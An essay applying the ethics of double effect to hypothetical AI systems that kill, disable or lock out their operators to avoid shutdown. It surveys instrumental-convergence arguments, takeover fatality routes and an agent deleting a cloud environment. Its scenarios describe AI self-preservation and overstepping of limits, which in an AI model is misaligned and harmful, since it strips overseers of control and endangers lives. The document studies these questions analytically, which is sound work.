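# When an AI removes humans as obstacles: intended means or side effect?

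## Why an AI might remove humans, and what it means to intend a harm

Accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often include "obstacle removal", in which an AI system kills, harms or disables people because they could shut it down or hinder its plans. Such harm is hard to classify. An AI that kills its operators to avoid shutdown needs them only to be unable to act. Its plan would go just as well if they fell asleep at the right moment or forgot the password. One could therefore say either that the AI intends the deaths as a means of staying in operation, or that it intends only that nobody interferes and accepts the deaths as a foreseen side effect.

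Philosophers have argued about the human version of this question for decades, in the ethics of war, self-defence and abortion. They call it the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the difficulty of separating harms that an agent merely foresees from harms so close to the agent's means that they seem to be part of those means. According to the same entry, no clear resolution has emerged.

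Here, an AI intends a result if that result is the goal of the plan guiding its behaviour or a step towards that goal. This definition does not require consciousness or ill will.

### Why staying switched on helps with almost any goal

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental ones. For example, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) points out that a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. The chess goal gives it a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

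The general argument comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the usual examples: self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

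Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in order to criticise it. Their model has a finite set of states, each carrying some reward, and an agent that moves between them. The power of a state s is roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

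Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of the state itself, V* is the value of the best course of action available from it, E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In this model, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour staying on as favour shutdown, because staying on opens up more states. For example, if a patient agent can settle in any one of four states, one of them shutdown, and the four rewards all differ, then shutdown is the best state in only a quarter of the shuffles.

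Thorstad's main complaint is that people conflate three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help him with many of his aims, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He also objects to the shuffling argument. Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. The same theorem would then favour entering the network and never leaving. Either most agents would do this, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

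That objection seems right about counting states, but it does not apply to the chess machine, whose reason to stay on depends on its goal. However, a chess machine that also cared about its operators might let them switch it off, and here other writers share some of Thorstad's caution. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals, so the step from self-preservation to catastrophic resistance needs further assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.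 The catastrophe scenarios involve agents of this kind.

Experiments have not settled how strong the tendency is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies on how well they measured eight properties, including self-preservation. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real deployment. The systems tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating does not cover the stronger models released since.

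The question of intention requires only that some AI systems could have a reason to stop people from interfering, whether or not most of them would act on it.

### Three routes to human deaths

The most obvious obstacles are the operators who can reach the off switch. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that nearly everyone is an obstacle, because humans who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could build another, which might seriously rival the first. He expects that killing people would be easier for the AI than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt. A commenter on the post disputes this for very powerful AI, arguing that people would be a negligible nuisance to it, but grants that a weaker AI might struggle to make sure humans are no threat without killing them.

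People could also die for reasons that have nothing to do with interference. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of that AI safety organisation, separates three routes to mass death after misaligned AIs, which act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power:

- Killing large numbers of people may help the AIs to gain power, or to keep it afterwards.
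- Industrial expansion may kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking apart the biosphere for energy and material.
- The AIs may want to kill people for its own sake, or to alter them in ways that amount to killing them.

An AI that wants people dead as an end in itself intends their deaths. Greenblatt thinks such deaths would be only a small part of the total. Deaths from industrial expansion look like side effects, because the AI wants the energy and people happen to depend on the oceans. But his description of that route includes killing humans insofar as they "mildly get in the way", which is already close to removing them as obstacles.

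The dispute is about killing for the sake of power, which covers more than one kind of case. One example, from the reply to Soares, is an AI that makes threats and carries them out so that people back down. This AI benefits from its victims' deaths because they frighten the survivors. By contrast, an AI that kills its operators because they could switch it off gains only their absence from the controls.

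The difference between the routes also matters in practice. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would slow an industrial expansion only slightly, so an AI that cared about them even a tiny amount might well spare them. That much concern would do little to protect people whose deaths made a takeover more likely to succeed.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the principle that causing a harm as an intended means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. It is usually traced to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he does not intend the killing and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned this into four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect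 must not come about by means of the bad one, and the good must be weighty enough to compensate for the bad. The traditional version absolutely forbids intended killing of the innocent. Many secular defenders prefer a weaker version, which *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) states as a presumption against harming the innocent that is stronger when the agent intends the harm.

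The standard illustration compares two imaginary bomber pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) uses a version in which both pilots fight on the just side of a war and bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The explosion destroys both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children dead because their deaths will frighten the enemy government into surrender, and he aims at the facility only because hitting it makes an explosion big enough to kill them. The two pilots make the same movements, kill the same children and win the same war. According to the doctrine of double effect, the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly, while the terror bomber is not.

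If the children had left for the day, the tactical bomber would be relieved, but the terror bomber would need a new plan. Jonathan Bennett objected that even the terror bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the surrender. An AI's operators are not quite like either bomber's victims. The tactical bomber doesn't drop his bombs because of the children near the facility, whereas the AI acts only because the operators are in its way. But the AI doesn't kill them to send a message, as the terror bomber does with his victims.

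Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm is never permissible merely because the agent did not intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He may intend only to relieve the pain, but he still acts wrongly, because relieving that pain does not justify a death. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. If an AI killed its operators so that it could keep pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have, the good achieved would not be proportionate to the harm, even if every death were a side effect. Some intended harms, however, are justified. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the damage, with regret, and acts well.

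The doctrine has many critics, and by 2009 McMahan thought it had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. Judith Jarvis Thomson found it absurd that a pilot should have to examine his intentions to find out whether he may drop his bombs. McMahan replies that defenders need not require this, since a pilot who wants to know whether he may bomb usually settles his intention only after he has an answer. Some critics, including T. M. Scanlon, think that intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible but can reveal what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. So someone who agrees with Scanlon can still care a good deal about whether an AI intended its operators' deaths.

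### The shutdown case

Suppose an AI is working on a long project and expects its operators to stop it tomorrow. Its goal is to finish the project. To do that, it needs the operators to be unable to interfere, whether or not they come to any other harm. It could lock them out, disable them for a time, or kill them.

- Version A: the AI kills the operators, and they cannot act because they are dead. Nothing else holds them back.
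- Version B: the AI does something that disables the operators at once and kills them later. The disablement alone would have outlasted the project.
- Version C: the AI locks the operators out of the controls and leaves them unharmed.

The condition in version B matters because if the operators would otherwise have recovered in time to intervene, their deaths would ultimately keep them from the switch, and B would be a slower form of A.

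Version C is less fanciful than it may sound. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats total incapacitation as the clearest way for an AI to stop people from setting goals, but lists others, such as a communications failure that keeps a government or a company board from meeting. In December 2025, an AI agent inadvertently deleted and rewrote an Amazon cloud environment. The outage lasted more than 13 hours, and people lost the use of their systems although no one had attacked them.

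An AI that chose A when it could have chosen C did more harm than it had to, which makes the killing worse. But this does not show that the AI intended the deaths, since a careless agent may take the lethal option because it is the first one it finds. What the AI intends in A and B depends on the account of intention, and the main accounts have different problems.

On the strict view of intention, an agent intends as a means only what it takes to be minimally necessary for its end. The deaths in version B are therefore not intended as a means, since they come after the useful work is over. Version A is harder, because defenders of the view must maintain that the AI does not intend the operators to be dead, even though being dead is what stops them. They must also accept, as McMahan points out, that the doctrine of double effect would prohibit very few killings, since hardly any end strictly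 requires that someone die.

People who think the AI also intends the deaths have more trouble with B. Philippa Foot suggested that a killing can be so close, causally or conceptually, to what an agent strictly intends that we must treat it as intended too. In A the connection could hardly be closer. In B some time passes between the disabling and the death, so anyone who appeals to closeness has to decide whether the interval breaks the connection, and why an hour would break it if a second does not.

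Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose, and harms them by doing so. A and B look alike on this test, because in both the AI deliberately acts on the operators and they die as a result. Quinn's followers have to explain why this similarity matters more than the different role death plays in the two plans. They also have to decide how to treat C, where it is unclear whether losing control of a machine harms the operators at all.

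Others doubt that there is a sharp line to find. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues that the bomber example leaves the psychologies of the two pilots underdetermined. The same could be said of A and B, since neither version specifies whether the AI would try again if the operator survived. A sceptic must decide whether such details could ever settle the question and, if not, what should replace the words "intended" and "foreseen" in describing what the AI did.

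## The view that only incapacity is intended

On the strict view of intention, an AI that kills its operators to avoid shutdown intends to make them unable to act and merely foresees their deaths. Many people already draw the same distinction about killing in self-defence, though it can seem contrived.

### Aquinas on self-defence

Aquinas took up that case in an article of his *Summa Theologica* called *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. The earlier theologian Augustine had held that only soldiers and public officials may kill a man to avoid being killed by him. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention", and that the intended effect determines what kind of act it is. Self-defence can both save the defender's life and kill the aggressor. On this reading, Augustine's ban applies only to someone who intends the killing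 as a way of saving himself.

Aquinas did not allow private people to kill as a means of staying alive. He reserved intentional killing for those with public authority, such as soldiers. In his view, a private defender acts lawfully only because he does not intend the death. McMahan points out that this assumes a person can be certain his blow will kill and still not intend the death.

The founding example of the doctrine of double effect is therefore a case of obstacle removal. The defender wants nothing from the attacker and would have preferred that he never came. He strikes only because the attacker will otherwise harm him. The AI in the shutdown case is in the same position with its operators. If the defender can kill the attacker without intending his death, it is hard to see why the AI couldn't kill its operators without intending theirs.

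The attacker is in the wrong and the operators are not. That matters a great deal to whether the killing is justified, but it doesn't change what the killer is trying to do. The Catholic philosophers Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, a long defence of their theory of action, hold that Aquinas's analysis of intention doesn't depend on the attack being unjust. They also describe a shopkeeper who wrongly thinks a young man is about to rob her at gunpoint. She aims at his shoulder but hits his heart. She meant to stop a robbery, even though none was about to happen.

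The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another interpretation of Aquinas, on which he forbids defenders to make killing the goal that guides their efforts, because they would then fight more viciously than defence requires. The Virtue Blog's *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* (2016) argues that Grisez and Finnis have misread him. But the strict view doesn't depend on Aquinas, since Jonathan Bennett, a critic of the doctrine, derived an even stricter version from the theory of action.

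### Bennett's terror bomber

Bennett gave the argument in a 1981 contribution to The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. He started from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that intentions explain conduct. On this view, what you intend depends on which of your beliefs give your reasons for acting. The test of whether a bomber intends civilian deaths is therefore whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed no civilians would die. The answer should be yes for the terror bomber and no for the tactical bomber.

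The question separates the terror bomber from the tactical bomber only if each man, in giving up his belief about the deaths, also revises his beliefs about what would result from them and leaves the rest alone. The terror bomber then expects no collapse of morale and cancels, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory. If the terror bomber gives up only his belief about the deaths, he still believes the raid will break the enemy's morale, so he flies anyway. If both men also give up every belief causally tied to the deaths, the tactical bomber stays at home too, because he thinks the factory can't blow up without killing people.

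So far this agrees with the usual verdict on the two pilots. Bennett then described a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. The politician is sure that a union broken up for a month will never re-form, but he would have just as much reason to act if he thought it would recover in January and flourish for years. He seems to intend the one-month break-up and only expect the union to stay broken up after that.

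This view rests on the principle that an agent intends a result with several parts only if the agent intends each part. Ending the union means putting it out of action both in December and from January onwards. The politician doesn't intend the later part, so he has knowingly ended the union without intending to end it.

The same reasoning applies to people. The terror bomber needs his victims' bodies to be "inoperative" for long enough that everyone believes they are dead, and he needs that belief to last until the war ends. His plan does not require the condition to be permanent. He knows that it will be, but if Bennett's principle is right, he does not intend the deaths. The principle would also imply that an arsonist who burns a building for the insurance money does not intend to destroy it forever, because he needs it in ashes only until the insurance company pays.

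Bennett thought these results absurd, and said he would be charmed, and astonished, if any of the moralists he was criticising accepted them. He could find no way to avoid them, and he concluded that the idea of what someone "intends as a means" is too unstable to have moral significance.

The union example, however, isn't absurd, and it is closer to the shutdown case than the bombing is. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe something about his victims. The politician is removing an obstacle. He needs certain people not to do a certain thing before a certain date, and that is all the AI needs.

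Bennett's argument distinguishes death from the incapacity the agent intends by how long each lasts, so it works only when the agent needs its victims out of the way for a limited time. It applies to the AI in the shutdown case, whose project will end. But an AI trying to prevent people from ever building a rival would need them out of the way for good, and being permanently out of action is not far from being dead. A defender of the strict view could still say that this AI needs people to be permanently unable to interfere, which is possible while they are alive, say in a prison. That seems right, but it relies on a distinction between kinds of incapacity that Bennett's argument doesn't supply.

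### The flame-thrower and the narrow conception

In McMahan's main example, someone faces an unjust and potentially lethal attack, and the only defence is to shoot the attacker at close range with a flame-thrower. The defender knows that the fire will kill the attacker. Followers of Aquinas would say that the defender can still fire intending only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing the death. McMahan rejects their wider view that private people may never kill intentionally, but he finds this claim "quite plausible".

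McMahan calls the strict view the narrow conception of an intended means. On his definition, an agent intends an effect only under the description that gives the agent a reason to pursue it, and that description may include only what is "minimally necessary to achieve her end". The defender fires because the attacker will then stop. The attacker will also burn to death, but that isn't the defender's reason for firing.

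In this definition, "necessary" means required for the defender's end, and his end is only to stop the attack. If he has only a flame-thrower, he cannot avoid killing the attacker, but the death is still not necessary in this sense because it contributes nothing he needs.

### Versions A and B

Bennett's question is whether the AI would have been less likely to act if it had expected the operators to survive. In version B it would not, because the earlier disablement would still have kept them from the controls. The AI therefore does not intend their deaths as a means.

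In version A, the same question at first has the opposite answer, because only death keeps these operators from the switch. If the AI had expected them to survive, it would also have expected them to shut it down, and it would have needed another plan. To defend the strict view, one has to divide the operators' deaths into parts, as Bennett divided the end of the union. Being dead involves being unable to act until the project is finished, and also being unable to act afterwards. If the AI had expected the operators to revive unharmed the day after the project ended, it would still have gone ahead. It therefore has a reason to bring about only the temporary incapacity, and on the strict view that is all it intends.

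People often do one thing while intending only some of what it amounts to. This is a reply to the possible objection that the AI in version A has only one thing to intend, because nothing happens to the operators except that they die. Finnis and colleagues give the example of a farmer who castrates his calves to make them fat and manageable. He knows that the same cut makes them sterile, but he isn't trying to make them sterile. He would be better off with fat, calm, fertile calves, since he now has to hire bulls for breeding. They also describe a woman with an uncontrollable stutter who testifies at her brother's trial. Her stutter is part of her act of speaking, but she doesn't intend it.

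Surprisingly, then, Finnis and colleagues would probably say the AI in version A *does* intend the deaths. In one of their cases, a spy's house guest has found out about his treason. He needs only her silence, and he is sorry to lose her company, but he decides to kill her, pushes her over a cliff and checks that she is dead. They insist that he intends her death, because he chose to kill her in order to silence her. They define intention by the proposal the agent actually adopted, even if a milder one would have served him just as well.

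Finnis and colleagues treat a notorious obstetric case differently. A baby's head is stuck in the birth canal, mother and baby will both die if nobody acts, and a surgeon crushes the baby's skull to save the mother. This is also a case of removing an obstacle. They argue that the surgeon aims only to make the head smaller, because the baby's death contributes nothing to this and the surgeon would do the same if the baby had already died.

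The operators' deaths in version B likewise contribute nothing. Those in version A are more like the death of the spy's guest, because if the operators had already died, the AI would have had nothing left to do. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) seems to separate cases similarly. She holds that a private person who kills in self-defence must be able to plead that the death was a side effect of warding off the attack. They may use violence that will in fact kill, if there is no other defence, but may not shoot to kill, set lethal traps or lay poison. Poison typically protects its user by killing the enemy, and the AI in version A protects itself in the same way.

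On McMahan's narrow conception, the AI does not intend the deaths in either version. On a second view, what an agent intends depends on the plan it adopted, so the AI does not intend the deaths in B. In A, it intends them if it settled on killing the operators, but not if it settled on doing something to their bodies that would stop them and would also kill them. The second view gives a more believable account of the spy. It also allows two AIs to do the same thing to the same people with different intentions.

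An AI might also never have distinguished killing the operators from incapacitating them. Bennett reports Gilbert Harman's suggestion that if someone thinks of two results only as a lump, we shouldn't say that he intends one without the other, even if he would have been content with one. If the AI's planning contained only "remove the operators", then on this suggestion we shouldn't say that it intended only their incapacity.

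### What favours the view

The main attraction of the strict view is that it matches what the agent would accept as success. If the operators in version A fell into a coma and woke after the project had ended, the AI's plan would have fully succeeded. An AI that wanted them dead for its own satisfaction would have failed completely and would have a reason to try again. The view also sensibly predicts that an AI that intends only incapacity, unlike one that intends death, has no reason to pursue an operator who has resigned, moved abroad and lost all access to the system.

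Finnis and colleagues make a similar observation about self-defence. A genuine defender stops once the attacker is wounded or runs away, whereas someone using the attack as an excuse to kill an old enemy may well finish him off. They rightly treat this difference as a sign of what the person intended, not as a definition of intention. Their critic Jean Porter imagines a doctor who tries to kill a patient to end the patient's pain, and stops when the first attempt happens to relieve the pain without killing the patient. It seems plain that the doctor tried to kill her patient, even though she stopped once the pain was gone. If so, what an agent would settle for is good evidence of its goal but does not always show what means it chose.

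The strict view also gives a humane account of self-sacrifice. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, few people would call it suicide, although the destruction of his body protects the others. On the strict view, he intends to shield them and foresees that he will die. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good reply from Shelly Kagan. If somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that the shover intended the harm, even though the shover also needs only a body between the grenade and the others. Perhaps we describe the two cases differently because we admire the soldier and condemn the shover. If so, the soldier's case is weaker evidence for the strict view than it first appears.

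### The charge of permissiveness

McMahan complains that the strict view leaves very few killings intended. Someone who murders a witness to silence him needs only his silence. Even someone who kills a rich uncle for the inheritance needs the uncle only to appear dead. The clear exceptions are people who want a death for its own sake. McMahan concludes that the traditional doctrine of double effect, combined with the narrow conception, becomes "limitlessly permissive".

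He worries that if the terror bomber doesn't intend his victims' deaths, common sense loses its basis for condemning terrorism while permitting some wars. Modern wars almost always kill innocent people, so anyone who thinks some wars are permissible must allow some killing of innocents. Common sense still condemns terrorism on the grounds that terrorists intend their victims' deaths and lawful combatants don't. It is also difficult to make an exception for the terror bomber, because whatever would show that he intends the deaths may show the same of the defender with the flame-thrower.

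Anscombe had already criticised a cruder version of this argument. She argues that from the seventeenth century onwards, philosophers and theologians came to think of an intention as an inner act that a person could produce at will. On this view, a person could make a wicked act lawful by "directing" his intention, which in practice meant telling himself "What I mean to be doing is" and completing the sentence. A servant could hold the ladder for his criminal master as long as he meant only to keep his job, and a devout bomber could destroy a city and regard the deaths of its inhabitants as accidental. Anscombe thinks it is nonsense to deny that one intends "the means you take to your chosen end".

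Her point about inner speeches is correct, but a defender of the strict view can accept it. What an agent intends depends on which beliefs actually motivate it, and it can't change which ones do by describing itself more kindly. Bennett's test comes from Anscombe's own theory of intention. Finnis and colleagues likewise hold that adult children who find a way to hasten a parent's death before the medical bills consume the estate intend that death, whatever they tell themselves or anyone else. An AI that described its aim as "preventing interference" would not make that description true by giving it.

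Her remark about means is more damaging to this view, at least in version A. If the AI chose killing the operators as its step, saying it intended only their incapacity looks like one of the redescriptions she complained about. The remark doesn't count against the view in version B, where the AI took a different step and the deaths followed.

The usual reply to the charge of permissiveness is that causing a death can be wrong even if the death is unintended. Aquinas condemned a defender who uses more force than he needs, whatever the defender intends. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas went further and held it unlawful to cause the foreseeable death of an innocent person, even unintentionally. Finnis and colleagues say that someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on the aircraft does something gravely wrong, although the passengers' deaths are no part of his plan. They also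 describe a hospital doctor who leaves a patient without medication she needs by midnight so that he can close a profitable deal. He doesn't intend her death, yet they think his offence may well be worse than that of a shopkeeper who deliberately kills a gangster for extorting money from her.

This reply depends heavily on proportionality. The philosophers Koons and O'Brien report that Grisez relied on it in the case of abortion. His theory allowed for excusable, unintentional killings when the benefits were proportionate to the death of the child, but he seems to have thought that they rarely, if ever, were. In the shutdown case, the benefits of the AI's action are also not proportionate to the harm it causes.

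The duty to minimise harm counts against it as well. Finnis and colleagues consider a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb when waiting a few weeks would have saved the baby at little extra risk to her. They say the surgeon has killed the baby unjustly, even though the death is a side effect. Michael Walzer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites with approval, thinks that those who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to run extra risks, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. By that standard, the AI should have locked the operators out even if this was less likely to work than killing them.

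These replies show that the strict view does not excuse the AI. Masek, in *In Defense of a Minimalist, Agent-Based Principle of Double Effect*, already accepts a limited role for the principle. He defines intention from the agent's perspective and doesn't expect the principle to explain our intuitions about every case. But the replies do not restore the contrast between the two bombers that McMahan wanted to keep. The bombers do equal harm for the same end, and we can suppose that neither had a less harmful option, so proportion and restraint apply equally to both. Anyone who still thinks the terror bomber acts worse must locate the difference in what he intends for the civilians, and on the strict view he does not intend their deaths.

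The terror bomber still intends something for the civilians. Bennett suggested that a determined defender of the strict view could say that he intends "a lengthy disintegration of the bodies of civilians", which is already a terrible thing to intend. The AI in versions A and B likewise intends living people to lose the power to act for as long as its project lasts. Quinn's revision of the doctrine starts from the fact that an agent can deliberately do something to people that harms them without strictly intending the harm.

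## The view that the deaths are intended too

The doctrine of double effect needs Quinn's revision only if the strict view is right and the terror bomber doesn't intend his victims' deaths. Many defenders of the doctrine think he plainly does. Some argue that killing is the means he chose. Others argue that the deaths are too close to what he intends to be separated from it. The two arguments rest on different facts, though people often confuse them, and the difference matters for an AI that disables its operators first and kills them later.

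### Killing as the chosen means

Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs his victims only to seem dead. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, replies that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, adds that something has to produce a convincing scene of slaughter. The bomber could have looked for another way to do this, such as holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill.

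In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) describes the bomber's plan as a chain in which he drops bombs to kill people, kills them to make them appear dead, makes them appear dead to demoralise the enemy, and demoralises the enemy to end the war. If the bomber says that he intends only the appearance of death, he mistakes the killing, which is his means of producing that appearance, for a side effect. FitzPatrick grants that the bomber would be just as happy if, by some quantum accident, all the shrapnel missed the villagers and the shock wave only knocked them out. But the bomber can't make such an accident happen, and he has no knock-out bombs. His indifference to whether the villagers actually die shows only that he doesn't want their deaths for their own sake.

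This is a good answer to one of the main arguments for the strict view, that the AI in version A would count a long coma as complete success. That fact shows what the AI is ultimately after, but not how it set about getting it. In version A, the AI kills the operators to make them unable to act, and it makes them unable to act so that it can finish its project. Killing them is a step in its plan, so the AI intends it.

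The same argument does not apply to version B, where disabling the humans protects the project and their later deaths bring about nothing the AI wants. FitzPatrick draws the line in the same place with two cases of self-defence. In one, a woman cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes. She foresees that he may bleed to death, perhaps a full day later, because there is no medical help, but she doesn't intend his death. In the other, she shoots to kill "in order to immobilize him", so she does intend his death.

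The bomber can still deny that killing was a step in his plan. He can say he meant only to hit people with bombs hard enough to make them appear dead. FitzPatrick considers this sophistry but concedes that pointing to the chosen means isn't enough to show that it is. Someone could similarly argue that the AI in version A meant only to stop the operators' hearts, because people whose hearts have stopped can't reach a switch.

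An everyday example shows why this is hard to settle. A man paints a wall red to cover some graffiti, though any colour would have done. If he picked out red at the shop, he intended the wall to be red. If he grabbed the nearest tin and noticed that the paint was red, it seems odd to say he intended that. Similarly, an AI that compared several ways of stopping its operators and settled on killing them has chosen their deaths as its means. An AI that used whatever was at hand, knowing it was lethal, is more like the man who grabbed the nearest tin. The chosen-means reply is convincing for the first AI but much less so for the second.

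In other cases the reply does not apply at all. Delaney discusses one from the philosopher Mark Johnston, in which the enemy's leaders sit in an impregnable fortress and can see only screens that register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The other side detonates nuclear weapons over small civilian targets, and the leaders surrender. The deaths don't help bring about the surrender, because the leaders respond only to the screens, yet the case looks very much like terror bombing. The deaths in version B don't help achieve the AI's goal either, so anyone who thinks the AI intends them must appeal to closeness instead.

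### Foot's trapped explorers

The classic case of closeness is also a case of removing an obstacle. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes a party of cave explorers who let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave with the others behind him and floodwater rising. The others have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the rest if they do nothing. In the other, his head is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him.

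Foot wanted to show how ridiculous it would be for the explorers to call the man's death a side effect on the grounds that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". She was not trying to decide whether they may use the dynamite. She thought defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line. She asked "What is to be the criterion of 'closeness'" if anything very close to our aim counts as part of it.

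The explorers want the man out of the way, just as the AI wants its operators out of the way, and they would be glad if he suddenly grew thin. FitzPatrick points out that the chosen-means reply doesn't apply to them, because they don't kill the man as a means of blowing him up. Still, it is very hard to believe that they could intend to blow him to pieces without intending to kill him.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe the appeal to closeness as a transfer of intention. The agent strictly intends one thing, and the intention also passes to a harm because the harm is so close to it. Their paper begins with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. They also find the notion of closeness obscure. The saying is persuasive about the chicken, but it doesn't explain how to tell when intention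 transfers.

Delaney tried to answer Foot by arguing that a rational person who intends to dismember a man cannot avoid intending to kill him. In his view, the dismembering and the killing are either parts of one complex intention or two intentions that the person can't hold separately. He also sensibly ruled out "backsolving", his term for deciding which acts are permissible and then classifying their effects as intended or foreseen to fit. A criterion reached that way couldn't justify the moral verdicts, because it would already depend on them.

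In *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (2015), Delaney concedes that his earlier idea of a complex intention included too much. He took the idea from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that an agent who acts despite a strong reason not to has chosen the bad result along with the rest. Civilian deaths are always a strong reason against dropping a bomb, so the tactical bomber would intend them too. Nearly every death from an AI's industrial expansion would also count as intended.

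Delaney now calls the problem "technically intractable". He thinks defenders have to fall back on the approach of Potter Stewart, the American judge who couldn't define pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. Delaney adds a case of his own, in which a Navy SEAL must shoot out a switch in a dark room. The switch is directly behind a hostage's heart, so the SEAL aims by listening for the heartbeat, and fires. Delaney leaves open whether the SEAL intends to kill the hostage.

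### FitzPatrick on causing and constituting

FitzPatrick thinks that an agent who intends a means necessarily also intends any harm the means *constitutes*, but need not intend a harm it merely causes. Roughly, one state of affairs constitutes another if the other consists in it.

Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with several people on it to a track with one. The trolley's presence on the side track causes that person's death, but it is not part of what being dead or being killed consists in. In the cave, the dynamite blows the man to pieces, and his being blown to pieces is what his being killed consists in, rather than something that then causes his death. FitzPatrick says that the explorers can't aim at one without the other, just as someone can't aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

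FitzPatrick rejects some more obvious criteria for what someone intends. Certainty is not enough, because the person who diverts the trolley may be certain that someone will die and still not intend it. The test also can't be whether two descriptions pick out the same act. Diverting the trolley and killing the person may be a single movement of the hand, so this test would count the killing as intended. FitzPatrick therefore compares states of affairs instead of acts. Logical entailment is too narrow, since it is logically possible for a baby to survive having its skull crushed. FitzPatrick therefore disagrees with Finnis and colleagues about the obstructed birth. He thinks the surgeon intends to kill or seriously injure the baby, because the crushing constitutes that harm.

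The account applies only if the agent knows how the two states are related and the relation is natural, not a matter of convention. Suppose that under a university's rules, any student who gets an F becomes ineligible for financial aid. A teacher who dislikes the rule can give a student a deserved F and reasonably say that the loss of aid is someone else's doing. The people in the cave can't say the same about the man's death, because the relation between blowing him up and killing him is natural. In version C, the AI might have an excuse like the teacher's. If the operators' employer had a policy of dismissing anyone who lost access to the system, the AI could lock them out without intending that they lose their jobs.

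### Which state constitutes which

FitzPatrick's criterion is harder to apply to the shutdown case than to the cave. In the cave, the state that the explorers admit to intending constitutes the death. In version A, the strict view says that the AI intends the operators to be unable to act. Being dead constitutes being unable to act, but the reverse doesn't hold, since people can be unable to act while asleep, paralysed or locked in a room. If incapacity is the only thing the AI intends, the criterion does not show that it intends death.

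Whether FitzPatrick's criterion gives that result depends on how the AI makes the operators unable to act. If it uses an explosion that destroys their bodies, the case is like the cave. The AI intends the destruction of their bodies as a means, and that destruction constitutes their being killed. Saying that the AI wanted only to damage the bodies doesn't help, because FitzPatrick designed his account to block that defence. So his criterion can strengthen the chosen-means reply in version A, but only once we know what the AI meant to do to the operators.

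If an AI needed people to be completely and permanently out of action, whether it intended their deaths would depend on what "completely" covers. A prisoner for life may be unable to interfere with anything and still have thoughts, friends and a routine, while a person in an irreversible coma has lost far more. Some philosophers hold that permanent loss of consciousness is the death of the person, even if the body goes on living. If they are right, then on FitzPatrick's account an AI that set out to destroy its operators' consciousness forever would intend their deaths. On the more usual view, it would intend something different from death but about as bad. Neither conclusion follows for an AI that needs only to stop people from interfering, even if it needs to stop them permanently.

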